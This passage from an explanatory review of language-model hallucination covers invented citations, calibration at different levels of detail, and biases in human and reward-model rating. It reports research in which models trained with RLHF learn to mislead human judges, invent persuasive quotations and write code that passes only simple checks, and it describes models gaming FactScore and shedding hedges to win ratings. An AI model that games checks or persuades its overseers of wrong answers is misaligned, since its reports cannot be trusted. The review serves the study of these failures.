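Xu and colleagues also sorted the references by publication year. They found that 28% of those dated 2000 were invented, and the share rose to 99% for 2025. Training cut-offs explain part of this increase, because developers released the models between December 2024 and September 2025, so the training data could include few papers from 2025. Recent papers have also had less time to collect mentions.

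The rate of invented references for each year also depends on how the references were dated. An invented paper has no real publication date, so it is counted under the year the model gave it. If models tend to give invented papers recent dates, the rate for recent years will rise even if the models have learned recent papers as well as old ones.

Naser's prompts partly avoid this problem because they specified what kind of work to list. When they asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, 74% of the references failed the strict test, compared with 55% when they asked for the most important papers on a topic. All ten models did worse on the recent papers. This comparison still does not separate the effect of age from that of fame, since the most important papers are also the most widely cited.

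Both rates are well above the overall 42%, probably because other prompts gave the models a list of real papers and asked them to choose five. Judging by the number of prompts, these lists may have supplied about 3,000 references per model. GPT-5 mini gave only 3,555 references in total, so its low rate may mostly reflect copying from the lists. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which supplied no such lists, the full-size GPT-5 invented 51% of its references.

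The references that models get right are often famous. Xu and colleagues found that the references appearing most often across repeated requests were well-known papers, such as those introducing NeRF in computer graphics and U-Net in image analysis. The references Naser confirmed had a median citation count between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100 citations.

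Invented references, by contrast, changed from one attempt to the next. Of the references a model gave in at least two of three attempts, 89% were real, compared with 29% of those that appeared only once. A model with no matching paper in memory spreads its probability over many plausible titles, as it does over dates for an unknown birthday. The lists of real papers may have inflated Naser's figures here too, since a model would tend to choose the same papers each time.

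Invented references differ slightly in form from real ones. Naser trained a classifier only on features of the text, such as the length of the title and the number of authors. It ranked a random invented reference as more suspicious than a random real one 88% of the time, and 83% of the time for a model that was not in its training data. Invented references had fewer authors, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. A person would hardly notice such differences when reading a single reference.

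Naser also found no invented references in 3,030 answers to prompts that told the models not to cite anything, and concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for references. But the result shows that the models followed the instruction, and is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

### What changes when the model can search

Most of these figures describe closed-book recall. Xu and colleagues turned search on and found no consistent effect, but they used a third-party service whose settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools. Naser tested no models with search and left out the largest models.

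In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the developers' search tools switched on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a standard format with a labelled slot for each detail. The experiment measures errors in these details, not the invention of whole papers. They checked most slots automatically against publishers' and library records, and a language model judged the remaining 6%.

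The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all three models together, except in the last row, which gives the range across models.

| Slot | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| First author | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Pages | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| Issue number | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| All slots | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
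| References with every slot correct | 60–68 | 43–50 | 23–39 |

Search seems to change the kind of errors as well as their number. Only 1.8% of the details were fabricated, while 10.1% were missing. Leaving out a page range is a mild form of abstention and far less harmful than making one up.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models still rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The results for recent papers are weaker evidence of this than they look, because the search tools may not have found those papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for 2025 to 35% for 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, before any of these papers came out, so the drop can be explained by slow indexing but not by memory. Gemini, which probably had the best search tool, got 83% of the details right for recent papers, while Claude got 55%.

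The best remedy was to take the details from a database. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models the official record and asked them to revise their references, the share of references with every field correct rose from 51% to 78%. The Cornell experiments also divided the work between a model and a database.

### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in the scientific literature. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 references, and 16 assistants spent about a month looking for them by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, including 603 they could not trace. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

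People made such mistakes before ChatGPT existed. One wrong title for a paper on image recognition appeared in 16 of the conference papers, and Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on a conference website. An untraceable reference is therefore not proof that someone used a language model.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with this by estimating the increase over the earlier error rate instead of judging individual references. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. The share they could not find was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed. By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (medicine), 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% in SSRN (mainly social science and law).

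Zhao and colleagues estimate from these rates that the four archives would take in 146,932 invented references in 2025. Despite its apparent precision, the total relies heavily on extrapolation. Their data ended in August, so they assumed that the trend continued, and much of the total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of the papers. The method could also overcount, because it attributes the whole increase to language models, although indexes may be slower to cover recent publications. It also misses real titles with false details, the most common kind of error in Naser's audit, which would make the estimate too low.

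Other evidence does point to language models as the main cause. Across the subfields of arXiv, the excess was higher where more abstracts had the typical vocabulary of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Models that invent references seem more likely to produce names that appeared often in their training data.

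These rates are far below the 11–95% in the laboratory audits, but the two cannot be compared directly. Authors choose most references themselves, use assistants that can search, and catch some of the errors before their papers appear. Once an invented reference is in a manuscript, it usually stays there. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

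In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of the 30 reviewers who answered admitted that they did not check references thoroughly. A convincing format probably makes it easier to skip that check.

### Errors about well-known subjects

Frequency does not account for every error. OLMo 2 32B failed to recognise about a third of marriages between two people whose names each appeared at least 100,000 times in its training corpus, even though it had many chances to answer "yes". BLOOM still missed more than a third of the quiz questions with 10,000 relevant documents. Even with search switched on, current models omitted or got wrong at least one detail in 32–40% of references to highly cited papers.

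A famous subject can have obscure facts. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, models gave the correct year for 98.7% of highly cited papers but the correct issue number for only 74.1%. Reference lists nearly always include the year, but many leave out the issue number, so a model's training data may contain a paper's title thousands of times and its issue number only occasionally. Page views and name counts don't measure this difference, which is probably why shared passages predicted accuracy better in LMEnt.

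Other errors occur because a wrong answer also appears often in text about the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. More text about Obama would not necessarily correct this, since much of it would also mention Chicago.

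## Calibration studies: how reliable specific and generic claims are

With search on, models gave the year of a highly cited paper correctly far more often than its issue number. These are separate facts, but a writer can also state a single fact more or less precisely. "Born on 9 November 1934" implies "born in 1934", which implies "born in the 1930s". A specific claim is never more probable than a vaguer claim it implies, because the vaguer one is true whenever the specific one is.

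### One birth date at four levels of detail

Suppose a model has read a little about Maren Holtby, whose real date of birth is 9 November 1934. We ask for the date 100 times and treat the share of answers that agree with each claim as the model's confidence in it:

| Claim | Confidence | Information | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 9 November 1934 | 6% | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Born in November 1934 | 20% | 0.73 | −0.65 |
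| Born in 1934 | 90% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Born in the 1930s | 98% | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The last two columns use the scoring that Ellinger and Groh introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026). The information in a date depends on *w*, the length in years of the period it names:

> *G* = log(1000 / *w*) / log(1000 × 365)

A correct answer earns *G* points, where *G* is 1 for a full date and 0 for an answer that only identifies the millennium. A wrong answer loses one point, and declining to answer earns nothing. At confidence *c*, the expected score of an answer is *cG* − (1 − *c*).

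A careful writer would stop at the year. The decade is safer, but it would be better only if confidence in the year fell below about 87%. The choice also depends on the penalty for errors, and if a wrong answer lost five points, the decade would be better. On a test that accepts only the full date and does not penalise errors, the first row is the only one that can earn points, although it is almost certainly false.

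### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography contains dozens of claims at different levels of detail. Most current scoring methods resemble FactScore, which measures the share of a text's claims that are supported. A language model splits the text into short claims with one piece of information each, and a program then checks each claim against Wikipedia or search results.

This score says nothing about how much the claims tell the reader. As Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out, a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. To see how far a model could exploit this, they trained Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious statements, or to repeat easy facts in different words. They then scored the biographies with and without a correction:

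| Biographies from | FactScore | FactScore with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

The correction gives each claim a weight:

> weight(*claim*) = −log *P*(*claim* | *H*)

Here *H* is a set of statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "is a person" and "is famous". A claim that follows from these has a probability of 1 and a weight of 0. If one subject in 100 was born in 1934, "born in 1934" has a weight of about 4.6, using natural logarithms, and a full birth date in that year has a weight of about 10.5. In practice, a trained model estimates the probabilities.

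The program then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, and checks only those. Suppose a biography says that Holtby was born on 14 March 1934, and the year is right but the full date is wrong. Plain scoring might count the date and the year as separate claims and award half marks. Under the correction, only the full date counts, so the biography gets no credit for the year.

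Jiang and colleagues built their uninformative models on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models inflate their scores this way. But developers have trained models to raise scores like FactScore, and such training could reward the same behavior. The corrected score is still a share of correct claims. A biography consisting of one correct date could score 100%, so detecting what an answer leaves out requires a separate measure of information.

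### Longer answers contain a larger share of errors

If a model knows some facts about a subject better than others, asking for more text should bring in facts it knows less well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google results if they found no support there. This procedure agreed with human judges on 89% of 786 sampled claims.

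In biographies, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small, but if the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one and nearly nine times as many errors.

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

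- **Errors lead to more errors.** They changed details in the first sentence of each biography, which lowered its accuracy from 97.1% to 83.0%, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The accuracy of the remaining sentences hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening). A false claim made the next one slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable effect further on.
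- **Long texts are harder to continue.** GPT-4o wrote 200 words about each person's career after a section on their early life that ran from 100 to about 400 words. The career section was 92.5% correct after the shortest opening and 92.3% correct after the longest.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 400 words divided equally between two. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when it could divide the text between topics.

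The first result is evidence against the strong momentum that ul Islam and colleagues inferred from runs of errors, although they studied smaller models. The third result supports the idea that the model runs out of reliable facts, since the total length was the same in both conditions. However, the test didn't measure what GPT-4o knows, and all three tests used only this model. The extra words may also have been filler that is hard to verify, which the procedure would count as errors.

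### Removing uncertain claims or making them vaguer

A writer who doubts a claim can leave it out or state it less precisely. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned this choice into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. Their theory covers both options, but the version they tested only removes claims.

In that version, GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims and then writes five more answers to the same question. Each claim's score is the number of new answers that contain it. The program deletes the claims that score below a cut-off and merges the rest into a new text.

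The guarantee comes from how they choose the cut-off. They take a set of questions for which people have already checked every claim, and for each question they find the lowest cut-off such that no false claim survives there or at any higher level. With 99 checked questions and a target of 80%, they would use the 80th-lowest of these cut-offs. A new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100, so there is at least an 80% chance that its filtered answer will contain no errors. This is an average over questions, so the chance may be lower for obscure subjects, and the filter may remove most of an answer.

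Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sources by hand. When a program removed about half the claims from the biographies, the share without any errors rose from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points. For mathematics, removing only a tenth produced a similar improvement. The program removed the entire birth date and birthplace from the biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, where vaguer wording might have kept the year or the country.

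Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, rewrote claims instead of deleting them. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. They started a set with the most common answer and added the answers closest to it until the set covered a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then wrote a statement intended to fit every answer in the set and none outside it. For example, "Kiev" as the birthplace of Pepi Litman became "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". A larger share produces a vaguer statement. They used half the questions to find the share needed for a given accuracy.

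They tested the method on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On the other half of each set, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer and stayed within the guaranteed range. They report that the small model was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but the comparison favors the small model. They changed the marking to accept vaguer answers, whereas GPT-4o's usual score of 38.2% comes from the original marking. GPT-4o also wrote the vaguer statements and may have added its own knowledge.

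The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. Their main results don't measure how much information this removes, but one example suggests that it can remove nearly all of it. At a moderate level, the model changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that Díaz was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

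Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measured the loss. In their method, Selective Abstraction, the model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and scores those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the selected claims into a new text.

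They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

> *I* = 1 − log(number of subjects the claim fits) / log(number of subjects of that type)

Wikidata had entries for 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0. The share of information kept is the new text's total score divided by the original's.

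Goren and colleagues tested Selective Abstraction on five models, using 183 biography prompts and 76 prompts on other subjects. Changing the threshold changes the balance between errors and information, so they compared methods by the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area means fewer errors for the same information. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies (36% for GPT-5.2) and 13% on other subjects. They also tried telling the models to match their level of detail to their certainty while writing. For the same amount of information, Selective Abstraction had a lower error rate than this instruction, by 12 percentage points on biographies and about 10 points on other subjects.

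Part of this gain may come from the fact-checking program, which counts a claim as an error if it finds no supporting evidence in Wikipedia. A true but obscure detail can fail that test, and its vaguer version is more likely to pass.

These procedures all edit an answer after the model has written it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to meet a target from the start, such as 90% of claims correct. To make the training examples, they had Mistral 7B write a biography and give its confidence in each claim, then removed the least certain claims until the rest met the target. They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%, fine-tuned the model on 3,302 such examples and tested it on 183 new people. The table gives the percentage of biographies that met each target:

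| Target | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of claims correct | 15.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

The model learned to respond to the target, but not precisely. A biography with no errors also meets the 80% target, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%. Even then, about three-quarters of the biographies would have missed the 80% target.

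Gong and colleagues show the loss of information only as a curve. At the same accuracy, the trained model wrote slightly more claims than the model that was only given the instruction. But they measured information by counting all claims, correct or not, so "is a person" counts as much as a full date.

### Few studies measure calibration at each level of detail

A method that adjusts a claim's level of detail works best if the model is calibrated at every level, which for dates could range from the day to the decade. At least, the model's confidence should not go up when a claim becomes more specific.

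Some models have failed this weaker test. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 how likely various claims were, along with a more specific and a more general version of each. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. On average, the models gave the specific version a lower probability than the original only 58% of the time, and the general version a higher probability 72% of the time. Equal probabilities counted as failures, which probably explains some of the failures, since models often answer in round numbers. The claims were about open questions rather than names and dates. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test with factual questions that take two steps to answer. A model should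 be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when it is given the answer to the first.

Ellinger and Groh come closest to measuring the reliability of one fact at different levels. They asked models for the birth and death dates of prominent people from a Wikipedia list, then reduced the answers to the year:

| Model | Correct as written | Correct when cut to the year |
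|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% |

About 60–67% of the answers that were wrong as written contained the right year. For some historical figures, only the birth year is on record, so any full date counted as wrong. In those cases, the model added a day and month that the reference source did not contain, rather than missing a known birthday.

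These figures measure accuracy but not calibration. Measuring calibration would also require the model's confidence in the day, the month and the year, and very few studies have measured this directly. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme tracked accuracy as their answers covered more of the samples, but they defined each level by the share of samples covered, and the same share may correspond to a year for one question and a century for another. Researchers don't yet know whether a model that is well calibrated about years is also well calibrated about days. Post-training, which can worsen calibration overall, might affect some levels more than others.

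### Detail that the genre expects

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. It answered 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. The year was right each time, so the model had apparently learned it and made up the rest. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes prioritizes a format it has seen in training, here the full date, over factual accuracy.

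Yona and colleagues tested this more widely with 12,452 questions that had correct answers at several levels of detail, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for a person's birthplace. Accepting the vaguer answers hardly raised the models' scores, because the models seldom gave any. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a language model state what the answers had in common. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare subjects. The models had often learned something about these subjects, but in less detail than their answers implied.

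A well-calibrated model can still state details that are probably wrong. If nearly every biography in the training text gives a full date, a model that matches the text will nearly always write one, even when it assigns 90% probability to the year and 6% to the day. The genre determines how precise the date is, and the information the model has learned affects only which date it writes.

In the length experiment, GPT-4o put its more reliable facts into its shorter biographies, but it may have just been following the usual template. Biographies usually open with well-documented facts such as nationality and profession, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o chose facts for their reliability.

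Instructing models to adjust how specific their answers are has had little effect. Ellinger and Groh told models to give the most precise answer they could rely on. Accuracy on dates rose by about 1 point for Ministral and Qwen and by 7 for Gemma. Shortening every date to the year would have raised it far more. Gong and colleagues' instructions did not help either. When Jiang, Liu and Van Durme asked Llama to make its claims vaguer, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever confidence level the researchers requested.

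Training worked better. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. On the scoring used for Holtby's birth date, multiplied by 100, Ministral's average score for dates rose from −24 to 30. Cutting all its dates to the year gave only 15, so the model had learned to vary its precision usefully. For Gemma, the largest of the four models they trained, cutting dates to the year scored higher than training (30 compared with 16).

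They then tested the trained models on other kinds of questions. They compared the precision of the answers using a language model as a judge and, separately, a combination of word count and *Granuscore* (2026), an automatic measure of how specific a text is. All four models gave vaguer answers more often where the original model had been less confident. The original models therefore already had some usable information about their own uncertainty, but were not using it to set the level of detail in their answers.

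Vaguer answers still need to be checked for whether they are informative. Ellinger and Groh also compared the models with a program that gave only generic answers, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. They ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, and preferred the more specific answer when both were correct. Even so, the generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that a weak system could look trustworthy just by being vague, and recommends reporting both how much detail an answer keeps and how much of it is correct.

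## Rater studies: what people and reward models score when they judge answers

Ellinger and Groh could train models to stop at the year because they had a reference source with the correct dates. Preference training usually relies instead on raters, who may not notice a false date.

### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what people's scores measure in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, including bad grammar, repetition, needless refusals and false claims.

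A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Grammar had no measurable effect, because the texts contained hardly any grammatical errors.

The low weight on factual errors may partly be a measurement problem. Raters agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything measured with noise. Raters' general impressions also affected their error checks. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different prompt, raters reported more factual errors, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

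In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers, adding hidden instructions to most prompts to change the tone or the complexity of the language. Crowd workers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The last column divides the crowd workers' figure by the researchers' figure, as a rough estimate of the chance that a crowd worker notices an error:

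| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The crowd workers missed most errors in every style except the cautious one, and they missed nearly all errors in assertive answers. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence per pair of answers.

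The ratios are imprecise. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight errors. They also knew what they were testing, and cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The crowd workers' figures come from a larger sample and show the effect of tone more reliably. The workers reported a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, with no sign that the assertive answers were more accurate.

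Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall scores. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this alone doesn't show that raters reward tone.

### Raters dislike hedging more than they like certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in four preference datasets that developers use for training. They searched for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% vs. 2.72%). In direct comparisons, text with neither did best, followed by text with an expression of certainty, then hedged text.

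A reward model trained on these datasets ranked the phrasings in the same order. Zhou and colleagues gave it short answers to questions about capital cities, with different opening phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the standard formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged answers means that the plain one should win more than 99% of comparisons. In the datasets, raters chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. Those texts were mostly longer than the answers about capital cities, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a reward model could well exaggerate a mild human bias.

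A further experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps reconcile the two studies, which seem to disagree about whether raters reward certainty. They showed 25 people the openings of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on nearly 90% of answers that expressed certainty and nearly 90% of plain ones, but only about 10% of hedged ones. Hedging greatly reduces reliance, but adding "I'm certain" does little to increase it because a plain statement already sounds confident.

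Hosking and colleagues' overall scores fit this pattern. The cautious answers scored lowest, and the authoritative instruction raised scores only slightly above those of ordinary answers. But the authoritative instruction also halved the number of errors that crowd workers reported. An authoritative tone may therefore make an answer's errors harder to notice even if it barely raises the answer's score.

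Raters have some reason to mark down hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to indicate their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But during training, a model can raise its score by dropping the hedge without correcting the answer. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models trained on human feedback did the reverse.

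### When a detailed guess earns more

A small model shows how much depends on whether raters notice errors. Suppose a detailed answer is true with probability *p*, and a rater notices a false one with probability *q*. The rater gives 1 point to a detailed answer with no visible error and −1 to one with an error they notice. A true but generic answer, such as "Holtby was born in the twentieth century", gets 0.5, and "I don't know" gets 0. The rater catches an error with probability *q*(1 − *p*), and each catch costs 2 points, so the expected score of the detailed answer is:

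> 1 − 2*q*(1 − *p*)

This is higher than the generic answer's score when *q*(1 − *p*) is below 0.25, and higher than the score for abstaining when *q*(1 − *p*) is below 0.5. The table shows how likely it has to be that the detailed answer is true. Three of the *q* values are the ratios from Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

| Chance that the rater notices an error (*q*) | Beats the generic answer if *p* is above | Beats abstaining if *p* is above |
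|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.57 (cautious answers) | 56% | 12% |
| 0.40 | 38% | Any *p* |
| 0.21 (ordinary answers) | Any *p* | Any *p* |
| 0.09 (assertive answers) | Any *p* | Any *p* |

If *q* is below 0.25, the detailed answer scores higher on average than the generic one, even when it is certainly false. In the earlier example, the model was only 6% confident in Holtby's full date of birth. A rater who catches every error would give that date an average score of −0.88. The average rises to 0.61 when *q* is 0.21, and to 0.83 when the tone is assertive and *q* is 0.09.

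Harsher penalties don't help much if raters rarely notice errors. If a noticed error scored −4 instead of −1, and raters noticed 9% of errors (*q* = 0.09), an answer that was certain to be false would still average 0.55, just above the generic answer.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of points, but the result is similar. If raters choose the detailed answer unless they notice an error in it, and they notice a wrong date with probability *q* = 0.21, a date with a 6% chance of being right wins 80% of comparisons with the generic answer. A reward model that matches this win rate scores the date 1.4 higher than the generic answer.

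The model uses the same *q* for every claim. In practice, people are far more likely to notice a wrong capital of France than a wrong birthday for an obscure botanist. The incentive to guess is therefore probably strongest for rare facts, which language models are also least likely to get right. The model also leaves out cases where raters mistake a true claim for a false one, which would make detailed answers less attractive.

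Some of what raters reward is easy to measure and remove. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts, and since 2024 it has offered rankings that adjust for style. The method adds a term to the usual formula, so that the predicted chance of one answer beating another is:

> 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *β* · *z*)))

Here *z* is the difference in a feature such as length or the number of headings, *β* is the estimated effect of that feature on votes, and *d* is the remaining difference between the two models. This adjustment removes the bonus for long, well-laid-out answers but does not penalize errors that nobody noticed.

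### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of what happens when raters can judge form but not facts. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations posted online.

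About 70 crowd workers compared answers from imitation models with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on questions from Natural Questions, the imitation models were no more accurate than their base models, and more imitation data sometimes made them worse. They also did no better than their base models on a broad set of exam questions or on programming.

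In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both ChatGPT and the imitation model give an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. Gudibande and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the imitation model's completely wrong. The crowd workers had no special knowledge of such topics and would have needed a long time to check the answers. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs, so replacing people with a model did not solve the problem.

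Imitation could improve accuracy when the training examples covered the material being tested. A model trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions improved greatly on that test and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. The general conversations taught the model how ChatGPT answers but covered too few facts, and the crowd workers' ratings did not reveal this.

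These models copied a style that raters liked. A model trained to raise its ratings could go further and learn which errors raters miss.

### Training that makes errors persuasive

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. In their reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In their programming task, another model wrote short programs.

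The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one fitted to ratings of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests to check programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes and access to the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs.

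People approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

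In terms of the earlier model, training lowered *q*, for example from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first row. In that set-up, people's verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that people tried.

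Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left 86–88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward models did not receive the passage. The model therefore could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so almost the only thing left to learn was how to argue persuasively. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

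They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup.

This is direct evidence that training on human preferences can reduce errors. The reward model was trained on people's votes rather than a list of correct answers, but with access to the passage, it could distinguish good answers from bad ones well enough to reward accuracy. In terms of the earlier model, access to the passage raised *q*.

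The evidence covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people. The original human results are therefore still a warning, but about a narrower case. The model learned to persuade a reward model that could not check its claims, and its arguments also persuaded people who could check them but had only three minutes. The programming result is less affected, although the program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

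Human feedback may also have contributed to Llama 2's gain on TruthfulQA after post-training, but that training included example answers too. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, which raters can judge more easily than obscure birthdays because many people know the right answers.

### Confidence before and after post-training

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied a model's explanations of whether political statements were true. People's ratings of how assertive the explanations sounded were only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. Raters see only the tone, but training on their choices changes the model's probabilities as well as its tone.

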